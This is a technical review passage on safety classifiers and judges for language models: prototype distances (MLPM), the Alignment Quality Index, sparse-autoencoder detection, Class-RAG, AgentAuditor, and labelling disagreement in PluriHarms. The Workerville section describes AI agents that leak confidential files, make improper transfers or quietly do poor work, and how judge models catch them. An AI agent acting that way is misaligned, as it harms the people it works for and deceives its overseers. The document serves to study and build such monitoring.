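Finally, MLPM adds up the layers' probabilities with learned weights. Training penalises the size of the weights, which pushes many to exactly zero and removes those layers from the calculation. The most useful layers were in the middle of Mistral 7B but near the end of OLMo 2 7B, so the best layers for one model may not suit another.

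### Accuracy and cost

Chrabąszcz and colleagues calculated the prototypes from WildGuardMix, a collection of ordinary and adversarial prompts, and tested the method on eight datasets. The table gives the average F1, here out of 100, and shows what each part of the method contributes.

| Model | Ordinary distance, last layer | Mahalanobis, last layer | Mahalanobis, several layers |
|---|---|---|---|
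| Llama 3 8B | 77.2 | 86.3 | 88.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.4 | 84.2 | 87.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 83.6 | 89.4 | 90.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.0 | 85.4 | 86.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from the distance measure. Using the last token also helped. Averaging over all tokens instead, as Kadadekar did with his Qwen models, lowered F1 by 1.7 to 3.3 points.

WildGuard scored 88.9, the highest of the separate safety classifiers in the comparison, and Llama Guard 3 scored 79.6. MLPM outscored WildGuard with only one of the four models in the table, OLMo 2 7B, but it reached 90.5 with a much larger Llama model, which has 70 billion parameters.

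The averages make MLPM look better than it would in ordinary use because false alarms barely lower the score on several of the datasets. Two contain only harmful prompts, so a filter that flagged everything would score 100 on them. In a third, WildJailbreak, 2,000 of the 2,210 prompts are harmful, so flagging everything would score 95.0, slightly more than the 94.7 MLPM scored with Llama. ToxicChat is a more realistic test because it consists of real questions to a chatbot, only 13% of which are harmful. Scores on it ranged from 64 to 77. But MLPM flagged only about 1% of prompts in separate sets of maths, coding and general questions.

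MLPM also missed some harms much more often than others. It misclassified the same 24% of prompts about stereotypes and discrimination and the same 19% of those about sexual content with all four models, but it didn't misclassify any prompt about violence, cyberattacks or hate speech with all four. A single harmful prototype may fit blatant harms better than subtle ones, although Chrabąszcz and colleagues note that people also disagree about the subtle cases.

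To see the effect on answers, the researchers had each model give a stock refusal whenever MLPM flagged a prompt. With Llama, the share of harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer fell from 36% to 16%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 2.5% to 5.9%. With Mistral, which had weaker safeguards of its own, harmful answers fell from 78% to 16%.

The method's main advantage is that it takes little time and memory. Checking a prompt against the prototypes in all of Llama's layers took 0.2 milliseconds, while processing a 256-token prompt took the model itself 40 milliseconds. The prototypes take up less than a megabyte, compared with about 16 gigabytes for a separate safety classifier. They also need few examples. With 1,000 labelled prompts instead of the full training set, average F1 was still between 84 and 87. A developer needs access to the model's activations, which companies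 that sell a model only through an online interface don't usually provide.

The choice of examples still matters. With Llama, prototypes built from an earlier version of NVIDIA's Aegis data scored 90 on that dataset's test prompts but only 62 on ToxicChat. Prototypes built from ToxicChat scored 84 on ToxicChat and 71 on Aegis.

### What happens when the model changes

Like any stored class means, prototypes can go out of date when the model changes. Chrabąszcz and colleagues show how much activations can change during training by applying the method to successive versions of OLMo 2 7B. Average F1 rose from 50 early in training to 80 at the end of pretraining, when the model had learned only to predict text. It rose to 90 after instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests and usually to refuse harmful ones.

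The experiment used new prototypes for each version, so it doesn't show how quickly old prototypes fail. Recalculating prototypes takes only one pass through the labelled prompts, but new prototypes can't restore a separation that further training has removed.

### Scoring a whole model with AQI

If safety training separates the clusters, the degree of separation might indicate how well a model has learned to distinguish safe from unsafe. *Beyond Refusals* (Borah, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Alignment Quality Index (AQI) to measure this separation. Unlike MLPM, which scores each prompt, AQI gives a model a single score.

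AQI combines two older measures of how clearly data fall into clusters. Let n be the number of points and k the number of clusters. Let W be the sum of squared distances from each point to its own cluster's mean. The Xie–Beni index is

XBI = W / (n × D²),

where D is the distance between the cluster means (the smallest such distance, if there are more than two). Tight, distant clusters have a low XBI.

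The Calinski–Harabasz index is

CHI = (B / W) × (n − k) / (k − 1),

where B is the sum, over all points, of the squared distance from the point's cluster mean to the overall mean. Tight, distant clusters have a high CHI. The final score is

AQI = λ / XBI + (1 − λ) × CHI,

with λ set to 0.5 by default.

Suppose each activation is a single number, with safe points at 0 and 2 and unsafe points at 8 and 10. The cluster means are 1 and 9, and every point lies 1 from its mean, so W = 4. The means are 8 apart, so XBI = 4 / (4 × 64) = 1/64, and its inverse is 64. The overall mean is 5, which is 4 from each cluster mean, so B = 4 × 16 = 64 and CHI = (64 / 4) × 2 = 32. AQI is the average of 64 and 32, which is 48. The other rows of the table use different points.

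| Safe points | Unsafe points | W | 1/XBI | CHI | AQI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2 | 8, 10 | 4 | 64 | 32 | 48 |
| 0, 0, 2, 2 | 8, 8, 10, 10 | 8 | 64 | 96 | 80 |
| −1, 3 | 7, 11 | 16 | 16 | 8 | 12 |
| 0, 2 | 8, 30 | 244 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 4 |

Duplicating every point raises AQI from 48 to 80, although the clusters are no further apart. CHI grows with the number of points, so unnormalised scores are comparable only between reference sets of the same size.

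The score can fall even when the classes don't overlap. In all four rows, a threshold of 5 separates safe from unsafe perfectly, so ROC-AUC is 1. The third row scores lower only because the points are more spread out within each cluster. In the fourth, one unsafe point has moved further from the safe ones, yet the score drops to 4. Borah and colleagues list this sensitivity to outliers among the index's limitations.

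The Alignment Quality Index combines the Xie-Beni index (XBI) and the Calinski-Harabasz index (CHI) because XBI is meant to capture local tightness and CHI global separation. But with two clusters of equal size, CHI is exactly (n − 2)/4 divided by XBI, where n is the total number of points. On a balanced test set of fixed size, both measures rank models in the same order, so the second adds no information.

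AQI uses a weighted average of activations across layers. Borah and colleagues train the weights to push safe and unsafe examples apart, so the index measures separation in a mixture of layers already optimized for that separation.

### Results for AQI

Borah and colleagues tested versions of Llama 2 Chat 7B and compared AQI with two scores based on the models' answers. One was G-Eval, in which GPT-4 grades answers against written criteria, and the other came from a language model used as a judge. They scaled all the scores from 0 to 1.

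| Model and test | AQI | G-Eval | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on general conversations | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| RLHF on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning without safety data | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| The DPO model, tested on red-team prompts | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

AQI gives the same order as the other scores. But the first and last rows describe the same model, and its AQI fell by more than half when the test prompts changed. So the score depends on the reference set as well as the model, although the paper's abstract calls it "prompt-invariant".

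AQI would be most useful if it could detect problems that don't yet appear in the model's answers. To test this, Borah and colleagues trained the DPO model further on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations without special safety content. G-Eval fell from 0.83 to 0.82 and the judge's score from 0.80 to 0.79, but AQI fell from 0.85 to 0.68.

They interpret this as an early warning that the model was becoming less able to recognise what is unsafe. That is possible, but they don't report that the model's answers later became more harmful or that attacks on it succeeded more often. The new training might instead have spread out the points within each cluster, as in the third row of the worked example, without making unsafe prompts harder to recognise. Measuring ROC-AUC before and after the new training would help distinguish these explanations.

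Another test raised the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, from 0.2 to 1.0. G-Eval fell from 0.82 to 0.42, while AQI only moved from 0.84 to 0.81. Borah and colleagues count this stability as a strength. It does make AQI easier to reproduce, but someone relying on AQI would not have noticed that the answers users receive had become much worse.

They also acknowledge that an AQI of 0.70 can mean different things in different models, and that two labels can't represent degrees of harm. A drop in AQI doesn't show what caused it. They recommend using AQI alongside tests of the model's answers.

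### Exam questions and harmful requests

AQI's test set, LITMUS, contains 10,000 one-line prompts. The 5,000 safe prompts come from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, and include questions about the Battle of Hastings and latent heat. The 5,000 unsafe prompts come from Anthropic's data and two other collections, and cover violence, hate speech, crime and explicit content.

These groups differ in topic and style as well as safety, so a model could separate them without learning which requests to refuse. Borah and colleagues mention that topic or wording could produce spurious clusters, but they don't test for this.

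Chrabąszcz and colleagues found evidence that the problem is serious. They applied MLPM to base models, which have had no instruction training, and to instruction-trained versions of the same models. Their tests included MMLU questions and XSTest, a prompt set in which many safe prompts contain alarming language.

| Model | MMLU questions accepted as safe, base model | XSTest F1, base model | XSTest F1, after instruction training |
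|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 91% | 76 | 97 |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 71 | 96 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 97% | 83 | 97 |
| Qwen3 8B | 99.9% | 81 | 92 |

Even the base models' activations were enough to recognise nearly all exam questions as harmless. Instruction training made a much larger difference on XSTest, where safe and harmful prompts are worded similarly. A test set meant to measure safety training should therefore contain more such prompts, or safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt. AQI's fall after the ShareGPT training may still reflect a real change in the model, but on LITMUS nobody can tell how much of it concerns safety.

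### The same features at different strengths

AQI and MLPM both need labelled unsafe examples. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (September 2026), Chen, Kur and colleagues tried to do without them. Their method uses activations from the last token of the model's answer, so it judges completions.

They first passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts each activation into a list of 16,384 features, most of them zero. In some of the models, a typical text activates around 100 features. They then sorted safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters and kept the features most often active in safe text, between 25 and 400 depending on the model. To score a new answer, the simpler version of the method finds the nearest cluster centre and adds up the absolute differences from it over those features, with a large total marking the answer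 as unusual.

Unsafe answers also fall in these clusters, so Chen and colleagues could compare them with the safe answers there. For each cluster, they listed the features active in more than half of the safe answers and those active in more than half of the unsafe ones. They then divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. The median of this ratio across clusters was at least 0.94 in all six models they tested, so safe and unsafe answers in a cluster activated nearly the same features. The two kinds of answer differed in how strongly those features were active.

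Any score based on cosine similarity could miss differences in how strongly features are active. Suppose a cluster's centre has two active features with strengths (2, 1), and an unsafe answer has the same features at (4, 2). The absolute differences add up to 3, but the cosine is exactly 1 because both lists point in the same direction. In practice the strengths may not all rise in proportion, so cosine similarity would probably reflect part of the difference.

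The overlap figure is also biased. Chen and colleagues trained the autoencoder only on safe text and kept features that were common in it. The figure counts only those features, so it could easily miss ones that appear only in unsafe answers. Their scoring experiments all used feature strength, so they don't show how well a method could do using only which features are active.

As a detector, the simpler, unsupervised version reached a ROC-AUC between 0.76 and 0.94, depending on the model. A classifier trained on labelled unsafe answers reached 0.97 to 0.99. The unsupervised scores are much better than Kadadekar's for similarity to a single safe mean, but his test was harder. Much of the safe text in this study was maths, code and exam questions, so differences in topic may have raised the scores here too.

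Chen and colleagues then added two kinds of harmless text that the method had not seen before, and its ROC-AUC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75. With the threshold set to flag 5% of familiar safe answers, the method flagged between 12% and 92% of the new harmless text, because it had learned in large part to detect unfamiliar text.

Chen and colleagues largely fixed this by using a few labels to adjust the scores separately in each cluster, because a single threshold suited few clusters. On Llama 3 8B, the threshold that flagged 5% of safe answers overall flagged none in 71 of the 98 clusters they examined and more than half in seven others. With roughly ten labelled examples each of unsafe and new harmless text, plus plenty of familiar safe text, ROC-AUC rose to between 0.73 and 0.89. With 1% of the unsafe and new harmless text labelled, it reached 0.96 to 0.99, about as good as the supervised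 classifier on the same test.

That 1% is about 3,100 unsafe answers and 540 harmless texts, which is a lot to label. The labelled examples also came from the same sources as the test, so another unfamiliar kind of harmless text could cause false alarms again.

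## Class-RAG: labelled examples retrieved at the moment of judgement

When users start making new kinds of requests, a developer who relies on class means or a trained classifier has to recalculate the means, adjust the threshold or retrain. Meta built the Class-RAG classifier so that its operators could instead add labelled examples to a library. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Class-RAG* that adding examples takes effect within minutes or hours, while retraining takes days or weeks.

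Class-RAG takes its name from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds relevant documents in a collection and adds them to a language model's prompt. Class-RAG retrieves labelled examples in the same way. It checks requests to image generators, so its reference examples are prompts. The same steps would work on a model's answers, although the Meta team did not test this. Later systems use these steps to judge what AI agents have done.

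### From library to verdict

The team built the library from CoPro, a dataset of labelled prompts grouped by concept, with 61,128 prompts in its training portion. For each concept, they sorted the safe prompts into seven clusters and kept the prompt at the centre of each cluster. They did the same for the unsafe prompts. This gave 3,484 safe and 3,566 unsafe entries. A large Llama model wrote a short explanation of each entry's label.

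To check a new prompt, Class-RAG embeds it and searches the library for the two nearest safe entries and the two nearest unsafe ones. It then puts all four, with their labels and explanations, into the prompt of a classifier, a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned for this task. The classifier outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability it assigns to "unsafe" is the score.

One prompt in the training data describes a surgeon whose steady hand guides a scalpel through delicate tissue. The picture could suit a medical textbook or it could be gory, so the right label isn't obvious. The search found these entries:

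| Label | Entry | Stored explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | A surgeon's "steady hand" guides a scalpel in delicate surgery | May trigger or glorify self-harm |
| Unsafe | A surgeon's steady hand uses a cutter in a complex procedure | May promote violence or upset people; filed under hate |
| Safe | A surgeon's "confident hand" moves a scalpel in precise surgery | Neutral, professional description |
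| Safe | A surgeon's confident grip holds scissors before an incision | Neutral, professional description |

The dataset's correct answer is "unsafe", and the training text cites the first entry as the reason. But the first and third entries describe practically the same scene. Kadadekar's check for contradictory labels would have missed this pair because it compared only identical texts.

The explanations don't resolve the contradiction either, because the model that wrote them had to justify the labels and harm categories it was given. This is why there is an explanation for placing an operation under hate.

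During training, the classifier learns to give its answer, then cite the examples it relied on and explain its reasoning. In use, it stops after the answer to save time. Chen and colleagues say the retrieved examples make its decisions easier to interpret. An operator can inspect all four examples, but can't tell from the output which of them affected the answer, if any did.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar prompts

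The Meta team compared Class-RAG with WPIE, a small model already trained on content-moderation data, and with a Llama 3 8B classifier fine-tuned on the same prompts but without retrieval. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The averages cover the original wording and eight kinds of altered wording, such as typos, extra spaces and lookalike characters.

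| CoPro test prompts | WPIE | Llama 3 without retrieval | Class-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, original wording | 0.981 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Familiar, average | 0.840 | 0.908 | 0.938 |
| Unfamiliar, original wording | 0.941 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Unfamiliar, average | 0.804 | 0.915 | 0.920 |

Retrieval made no difference on prompts in their original wording, where the fine-tuned Llama already had a perfect score to three decimal places. It helped with altered wording on familiar prompts, but hardly at all on unfamiliar ones.

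A perfect score is surprising when the labels include contradictions like the surgeon pair. The classifier may have learned a pattern in the wording of CoPro's safe and unsafe prompts that might have little to do with safety.

Altered wording can also make the search return unrelated examples. One test prompt describes a clock tower, with spaces inserted in the middle of words. The search returned two entries about old men, one about a dancer at a festival and one about a child. One of the four had an error message instead of an explanation.

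Two other datasets better test what happens when prompts change. I2P++ mixes unsafe image prompts with ordinary photo captions, and UD is another collection of prompts for image generators. Chen and colleagues first used the CoPro library alone, then added 212 to 1,691 examples from separate portions of these two datasets without retraining the classifier. The table gives the average over the original and altered wording.

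| Examples shown to the classifier | I2P++ | UD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.303 | 0.932 |
| Four from the CoPro library | 0.235 | 0.914 |
| Four, after adding 212 examples | 0.501 | 0.959 |
| Four, after adding 425 | 0.554 | 0.963 |
| Four, after adding 850 | 0.577 | 0.964 |
| Four, after adding 1,691 | 0.677 | 0.974 |

The first two rows show that an outdated library can hurt performance, since the classifier did worse on both datasets with four examples from the old library than with none. Adding relevant examples more than reversed this loss, and on I2P++ the first 212 provided 60% of the total gain. Showing eight examples instead of four raised the final I2P++ score to 0.721, but the longer prompt means every check needs more computation.

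The improvement on I2P++ probably overstates how well the classifier learned to recognise new harms. The dataset's safe prompts are all photo captions from COCO, which the team assumed were safe, and its unsafe prompts come from a different source. Once the library contains examples of both, the classifier can do well by recognising the style of a photo caption, much as a model can separate exam questions from red-team prompts in the Alignment Quality Index test set.

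The Llama classifier without retrieval averaged only 0.141 on I2P++, but it had no access to the added examples. The experiment shows that updating the library can work without retraining, though not that it works better than retraining on the same examples would.

Filters that use retrieval can also miss much of the unsafe content. In *RAG-Safe*, Salinas-Medina and Liu (2026) tested ordinary retrieval systems that caught 44% of it. They then added paraphrased examples near the boundary, made the retrieved examples more varied and adjusted the decision threshold to catch more harm, which raised the share caught to about 56%. Overall accuracy was about 66%. A classifier without retrieval behaved similarly, which suggests that the improvement did not depend on retrieval.

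### When the policy changes

If a company changes its mind about surgical images, the old entries still describe surgery accurately but have the wrong labels.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the classifier would follow changed labels by reversing every label in the library and deleting the explanations. The classifier's verdict changed from safe to unsafe for 99.49% of the prompts labelled safe in CoPro, but from unsafe to safe for only 12.29% of those labelled unsafe.

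An operator can therefore make the filter stricter by editing the library, but may be unable to make it more permissive that way. If a company relabelled all its surgical entries as safe, the classifier might still block most of the surgical prompts it blocked before. The team attributes this to Llama 3's safety training. The classifier's fine-tuning on CoPro, which taught it the original labels, may also contribute.

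However, reversing every label at once is an extreme test. A real policy change would usually affect one subject and come with new explanations, so the classifier might follow it more easily.

A judge that has not been fine-tuned on the old labels may adapt better. *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives an off-the-shelf language model a memory of labelled records, each showing what an AI agent did during a task. The model writes out reasoning that connects each record to its label. When a new record arrives, a search finds the eight most similar records in memory, then narrows them to three by comparing the setting, the type of risk and the agent's behaviour.

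The test covered 1,476 records under two policies. Human experts judged ambiguous cases more harshly under the strict policy than under the lenient one. The table gives F1 out of 100 for four of the ten judge models.

| Judge | Strict, no memory | Strict, with memory | Lenient, no memory | Lenient, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 62.9 | 92.2 | 71.2 | 89.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.3 | 93.2 | 74.9 | 84.4 |
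| GPT-4.1 | 78.8 | 86.6 | 86.9 | 91.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.4 | 78.9 | 57.2 | 62.8 |

Without a memory, Claude did better under the strict policy and GPT-4.1 under the lenient one. The labelled examples improved both judges under both policies, so the memory could correct judges that were too harsh or too lenient. The smallest model in the table still did poorly under the lenient policy.

In each test, the memory came from the same dataset as the new records, and its labels followed the policy under test. The experiment therefore shows that judges can follow up-to-date examples, but it does not test how badly they would do if the policy switched to the lenient one while the examples were still strict.

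Accuracy depended heavily on which examples were in the prompt. On another test set, Gemini's accuracy was 81.2% without a memory, 82.8% with three random examples from the memory, and 96.1% with the three most relevant ones. With the entire memory in the prompt, it fell to 72.0%. Without the written reasoning, the three most relevant examples raised accuracy to only 83.3%. Luo and colleagues warn that wrong labels in the memory reduce the benefit.

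### Maintaining the library

Class-RAG always retrieves two safe and two unsafe entries, so adding safe entries doesn't displace outdated unsafe ones. Even if the operator adds a hundred safe entries about surgery, Class-RAG will still retrieve the two old unsafe entries whenever someone asks for a picture of a surgeon. The operator has to delete or relabel them. After a deletion, the next nearest unsafe entry takes the vacant place, and it may be less relevant, such as one about a knife attack.

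| What has changed | What the operator needs to do |
|---|---|
| A new kind of harm appears | Add labelled examples of it, along with similar safe ones |
| The policy becomes stricter | Relabel the affected entries as unsafe |
| The policy becomes more permissive | Relabel the entries, test the classifier, and retrain it if it keeps blocking |
| Another product has different rules | Keep a separate library for it |
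| A new embedding model replaces the old one | Embed every entry again and retest |

Chen and colleagues describe no procedure for finding contradictory entries. An operator could search for pairs with opposite labels and very similar embeddings, then have a person decide whether the policy distinguishes them. Recording which version of the policy each label follows would also help the operator find the entries to review when the policy changes.

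As with class means, stored embeddings can't be compared with those from a different model, so an operator who changes the embedding model has to embed the whole library again. If the operator forgets, a request for a picture of a surgeon might retrieve entries about cooking, and the classifier would use them to judge the request. The system would produce no error message unless the two models' embeddings differed in length.

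Re-embedding 7,050 short prompts is quick, and Class-RAG can do it because each entry includes the original text. A company that kept only the embeddings, perhaps for privacy, would have to collect new examples.

Re-embedding the examples with a different model can change the results, since the new model may find different neighbours. When the Meta team used WPIE's embeddings instead of those from its main embedding model, Class-RAG's average fell from 0.938 to 0.912 on familiar prompts. On unfamiliar prompts it fell from 0.920 to 0.901, below the 0.915 of the fine-tuned Llama without retrieval.

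Editing a library also takes longer than Meta's estimate of minutes to hours, which covers only the technical update. Someone first has to notice the problem, then find and label examples. Google's experience with advertisements may be closer to the full time needed. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that retrieves examples and reasoning to help a language model recognise new violations, and reports that it can enforce a rule against a new pattern within days.

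*Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Fuxman, Chia and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier Google system that groups similar advertisements, has a language model review one from each group, and applies that decision to the rest. This saves computation, but one mistaken review can affect many advertisements, just as one mislabelled library entry can affect every prompt that resembles it.

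Retraining may be less of a burden than it once was. Class-RAG's fine-tuning took less than 3.5 hours of GPU time. PPC Land's *Meta's secret weapon against content chaos* reports that in other Meta research, models trained by reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched or beat models trained conventionally on tens of thousands. A company could edit the library as a quick fix and retrain on the same examples soon afterwards.

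### Workerville's expert-labelled memory

Class-RAG took its labels from existing datasets and its explanations from a model, whereas *Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, October 2026) relied on experts for both. *Workerville* tested how pressure from a supervisor, messages from peers and biased memories affect AI agents doing office work. Six models each attempted 210 tasks under 16 combinations of these conditions, which produced too many records for people to judge one by one.

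The team adapted AgentAuditor into three judges, each with its own memory. One looks for unauthorised disclosure of information, another for harmful operations such as improper money transfers, and the third for work the agent has quietly done badly. For each judge, the team clustered the agents' records and selected the record nearest the centre of each cluster.

Three researchers then read every selected record in full and labelled it independently, noting the evidence and their reasons. They discussed their disagreements until they agreed on a label. The finished memories contain 241 records for disclosure, 238 for harmful operations and 477 for poor work.

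The memories deliberately include safe and unsafe cases close to the boundary. Under the team's rules, for example, an agent that tries to send out a confidential file commits a disclosure only if the file arrives. Two otherwise similar records, one where the file arrives and one where it doesn't, would show a judge where the boundary is. Borderline cases can make class means harder to tell apart, but they don't cause that problem here because the judge sees each retrieved record separately.

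However, choosing the record nearest each cluster's centre favours typical behaviour, so the experts may never see an unusual failure inside a large cluster.

For each new record, the judge receives the three nearest examples, whatever their labels. A new example can therefore displace an outdated one with the opposite label, which can't happen in Class-RAG. But all three may have the same label, which leaves the judge without an example of the other label for comparison.

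Luo and colleagues checked each judge on 200 records, half of them unsafe, that three other researchers on the team had labelled. The judges matched the labels 98.0% of the time on disclosure, 97.5% on harmful operations and 95.0% on poor work. The labels are a consensus among colleagues, and the stored versions don't show where the experts first disagreed.

The test may also have been easier than it looks, because a judge could retrieve a labelled record of another model doing the same task. The team kept the test records themselves out of the memories, but each task produced up to 96 records across models and conditions. Every judge in the comparison had a memory, so the results don't show how much the retrieved examples contributed to the judges' accuracy.

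## PluriHarms and inconsistent raters: disagreement about the reference labels

Workerville's experts settled on a single label for each record, which doesn't show how many other people would dispute it. To measure such disagreement, *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts, most of them chosen because they were likely to divide opinion.

### Where 100 raters disagreed

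A language model rewrote each of 5,692 existing test prompts at 11 levels of harm, from 0.0 (harmless) to 1.0 (clearly harmful). In a series about guns, the prompt at level 0.0 is a question about how to buy one legally, and the prompt at level 1.0 is a request for a guide to smuggling them. Li and colleagues used a search algorithm to pick 150 prompts on varied subjects from the resulting 62,612. Nearly two thirds of the 150 come from levels 0.4 to 0.6, so raters probably disagree about them more often than they would about ordinary requests.

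The raters, all in the United States, imagined that an AI system had answered each prompt helpfully and accurately, then scored how much harm that answer could do from 0 to 100. The ratings therefore apply to compliant answers, and a refusal of the same prompt would need its own label.

Average ratings rose with the intended level of harm (correlation 0.59), and raters disagreed most between levels 0.4 and 0.8. One of the most disputed prompts asks which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents, a question that could come from a student or from someone planning to hurt themselves.

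Li and colleagues also examined what predicted the ratings. Features of the prompt, such as the type of harm, explained 27% of the variation. Prompts involving child abuse, self-harm or crime received higher ratings, while those involving psychological or social harms received lower ones. Raters' traits explained only 2%, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. People who had seen more abuse online or used social media more gave higher ratings. Men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones.

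Some traits mattered more for certain subjects. For example, raters who considered religion important reacted more strongly to sexual content. All of these effects were small, and they are less certain than they look because the trait analysis allowed for differences between prompts but not between individual raters. It therefore treated 150 ratings from one person almost as if they came from 150 people.

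Even a model that combined prompts and traits left about 70% of the variation unexplained. Some of that may come from people whose own ratings are unstable.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, reanalysed the PluriHarms ratings to see whether they reflect stable opinions. The question comes from survey research, which has long found that people answer questions even when they have no opinion, or form one on the spot based on the wording.

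One test used three pairs of prompts that a single researcher had judged to ask for the same thing in different words. Both prompts in one pair ask how to raise a nuclear reactor's power while defeating its safety systems. One rater scored the first at 100 and the second at 0. Across the three pairs, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. However, the average rating differed by 15 points between the two reactor prompts, so raters may have seen a real difference in meaning.

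A broader measure covers most of the dataset. Ghafouri and colleagues had three language models sort the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater and each theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance of the same rater's scores in random groups of that size.

A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores varied as much within the theme as across random prompts. Most raters averaged below 1. The team then split the raters at the median, and the more consistent half was stricter, with an average rating 13.19 points higher.

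According to the PluriHarms abstract, filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by over 13 points, but the results in the appendix support smaller effects. The team repeatedly drew five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Using only the consistent half of the raters changed the labels of 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and using only the inconsistent half changed 11 labels. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. The 13 points are the difference between the two halves' mean ratings, so removing one half would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. Removing a random half of the raters would probably also change some labels, but the paper doesn't report how many.

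The ratio may also penalise careful raters, because prompts on the same theme differ in harm by design. Someone who scores every gun prompt 80 has a ratio of zero, while someone who gives 5 to the question about buying a gun legally and 95 to the request for a smuggling guide has a much higher ratio, despite judging the prompts better. This could also explain why the "consistent" raters were stricter, because a person who marks everything on a dangerous subject as harmful will count as both consistent and strict.

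Showing raters the same example twice is a cleaner test of their consistency. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, one person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's examples, with at least 20 others in between. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget.

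### Objections to the safety categories

Raters may also disagree because they are answering different questions. *Just a Strange Pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) studied 5,372 written comments from 637 people who rated AI-generated images. The raters scored each image for harm and could say whether it was biased, sexual or violent, but many of their comments didn't fit those categories.

Raters mentioned fear more often than any other emotion, sometimes about images they hadn't marked as harmful. Some found distorted faces disturbing, although developers usually count distortion as a quality problem. Others judged the prompt despite instructions to concentrate on the image. One wrote that the image was harmless but the prompt was definitely harmful.

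The raters also scored each image twice, once for how harmful they found it and once for how harmful others would. The preprint *Just a strange pic* (2025) reports that 79% of raters gave a higher average score for others. On a scale from 0 to 4, Black raters' average was 0.39 points above White raters' for harm to themselves, but only 0.19 points above for harm to others. A developer's choice of question will therefore affect both the labels and how much groups appear to disagree.

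A third of the raters wrote no comments and 14% wrote more than 20 each, so the comments overrepresent the most vocal raters. Text may raise fewer complaints about quality, though garbled answers could cause the same confusion.

### What wrong labels do to the score

Suppose the developer has a clear policy, so each example has a correct label, but raters get some of them wrong. A share a of the "safe" set is actually unsafe, and a share b of the "unsafe" set is actually safe. Let S and U be the average embeddings of the truly safe and truly unsafe examples. If the errors are random, the averages of the two labelled sets are

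safe set: (1 − a)S + aU

unsafe set: (1 − b)U + bS.

Subtracting the second from the first gives a difference of means of

(1 − a − b)(S − U).

With a = 0.15 and b = 0.25, the difference is 0.60 times its true length but points in the same direction. Completions therefore keep the same order, but a threshold set on the old scale will no longer be right. Chance variation also distorts a shorter difference more easily, so the developer would need about 2.8 times as many examples (1/0.60²) to estimate the direction equally well. If a and b added up to more than 1, the direction would reverse.

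Real labeling errors are seldom random, and disputed examples often lie near the boundary between safe and unsafe. A borderline unsafe example mislabeled as safe moves the safe average less than a typical unsafe one would, so the shrinkage may be milder than the formula suggests.

Errors tied to a topic do more damage. In an invented example, each embedding has two numbers. The first is +1 for a safe answer and −1 for an unsafe one. The second is 3 for an answer about drugs and 0 for any other answer, because topic strongly affects embeddings. Half of the 110 safe answers and half of the 90 unsafe ones are about drugs.

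The raters are too strict about drugs and too lenient about everything else, so they mark 25 safe drug answers as unsafe and 15 unsafe answers on other subjects as safe. Each labelled set then has 100 answers, and a and b are still 0.15 and 0.25. But drug answers now make up 30% of the safe set and 70% of the unsafe set. The averages are (0.7, 0.9) and (−0.5, 2.1), so the difference of means is (1.2, −1.2) instead of (2, 0), and its direction has turned by 45 degrees.

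The table multiplies each kind of answer into the difference of means.

| Completion | Correct labels | Random errors | Errors tied to topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, about drugs | 2 | 1.2 | −2.4 |
| Safe, other subject | 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Unsafe, about drugs | −2 | −1.2 | −4.8 |
| Unsafe, other subject | −2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |

Every safe answer still scores above every unsafe one when the labeling errors are random, but errors tied to a topic make sound advice about a prescription score below harmful answers on other subjects. More examples from the same raters wouldn't help, because they would contain the same mistake.

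Labelling errors can also depend on the raters' own views. In one experiment in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), more conservative raters found posts in African American English more offensive. If many such raters labelled a reference set, the dialect itself could lower a completion's score.

### Do the examples shown to raters influence them?

The anchoring effect is people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a value they have just seen. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) cites studies that found the effect even when the value carried no useful information.

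Developers often show raters examples so that everyone uses the scale the same way. PluriHarms showed raters a question about the weather in Seattle as the example of 0 and a question about trafficking children as the example of 100. For *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a safety study of chatbots talking to users with delusions, annotators practised on labelled conversations and saw the correct answers with explanations.

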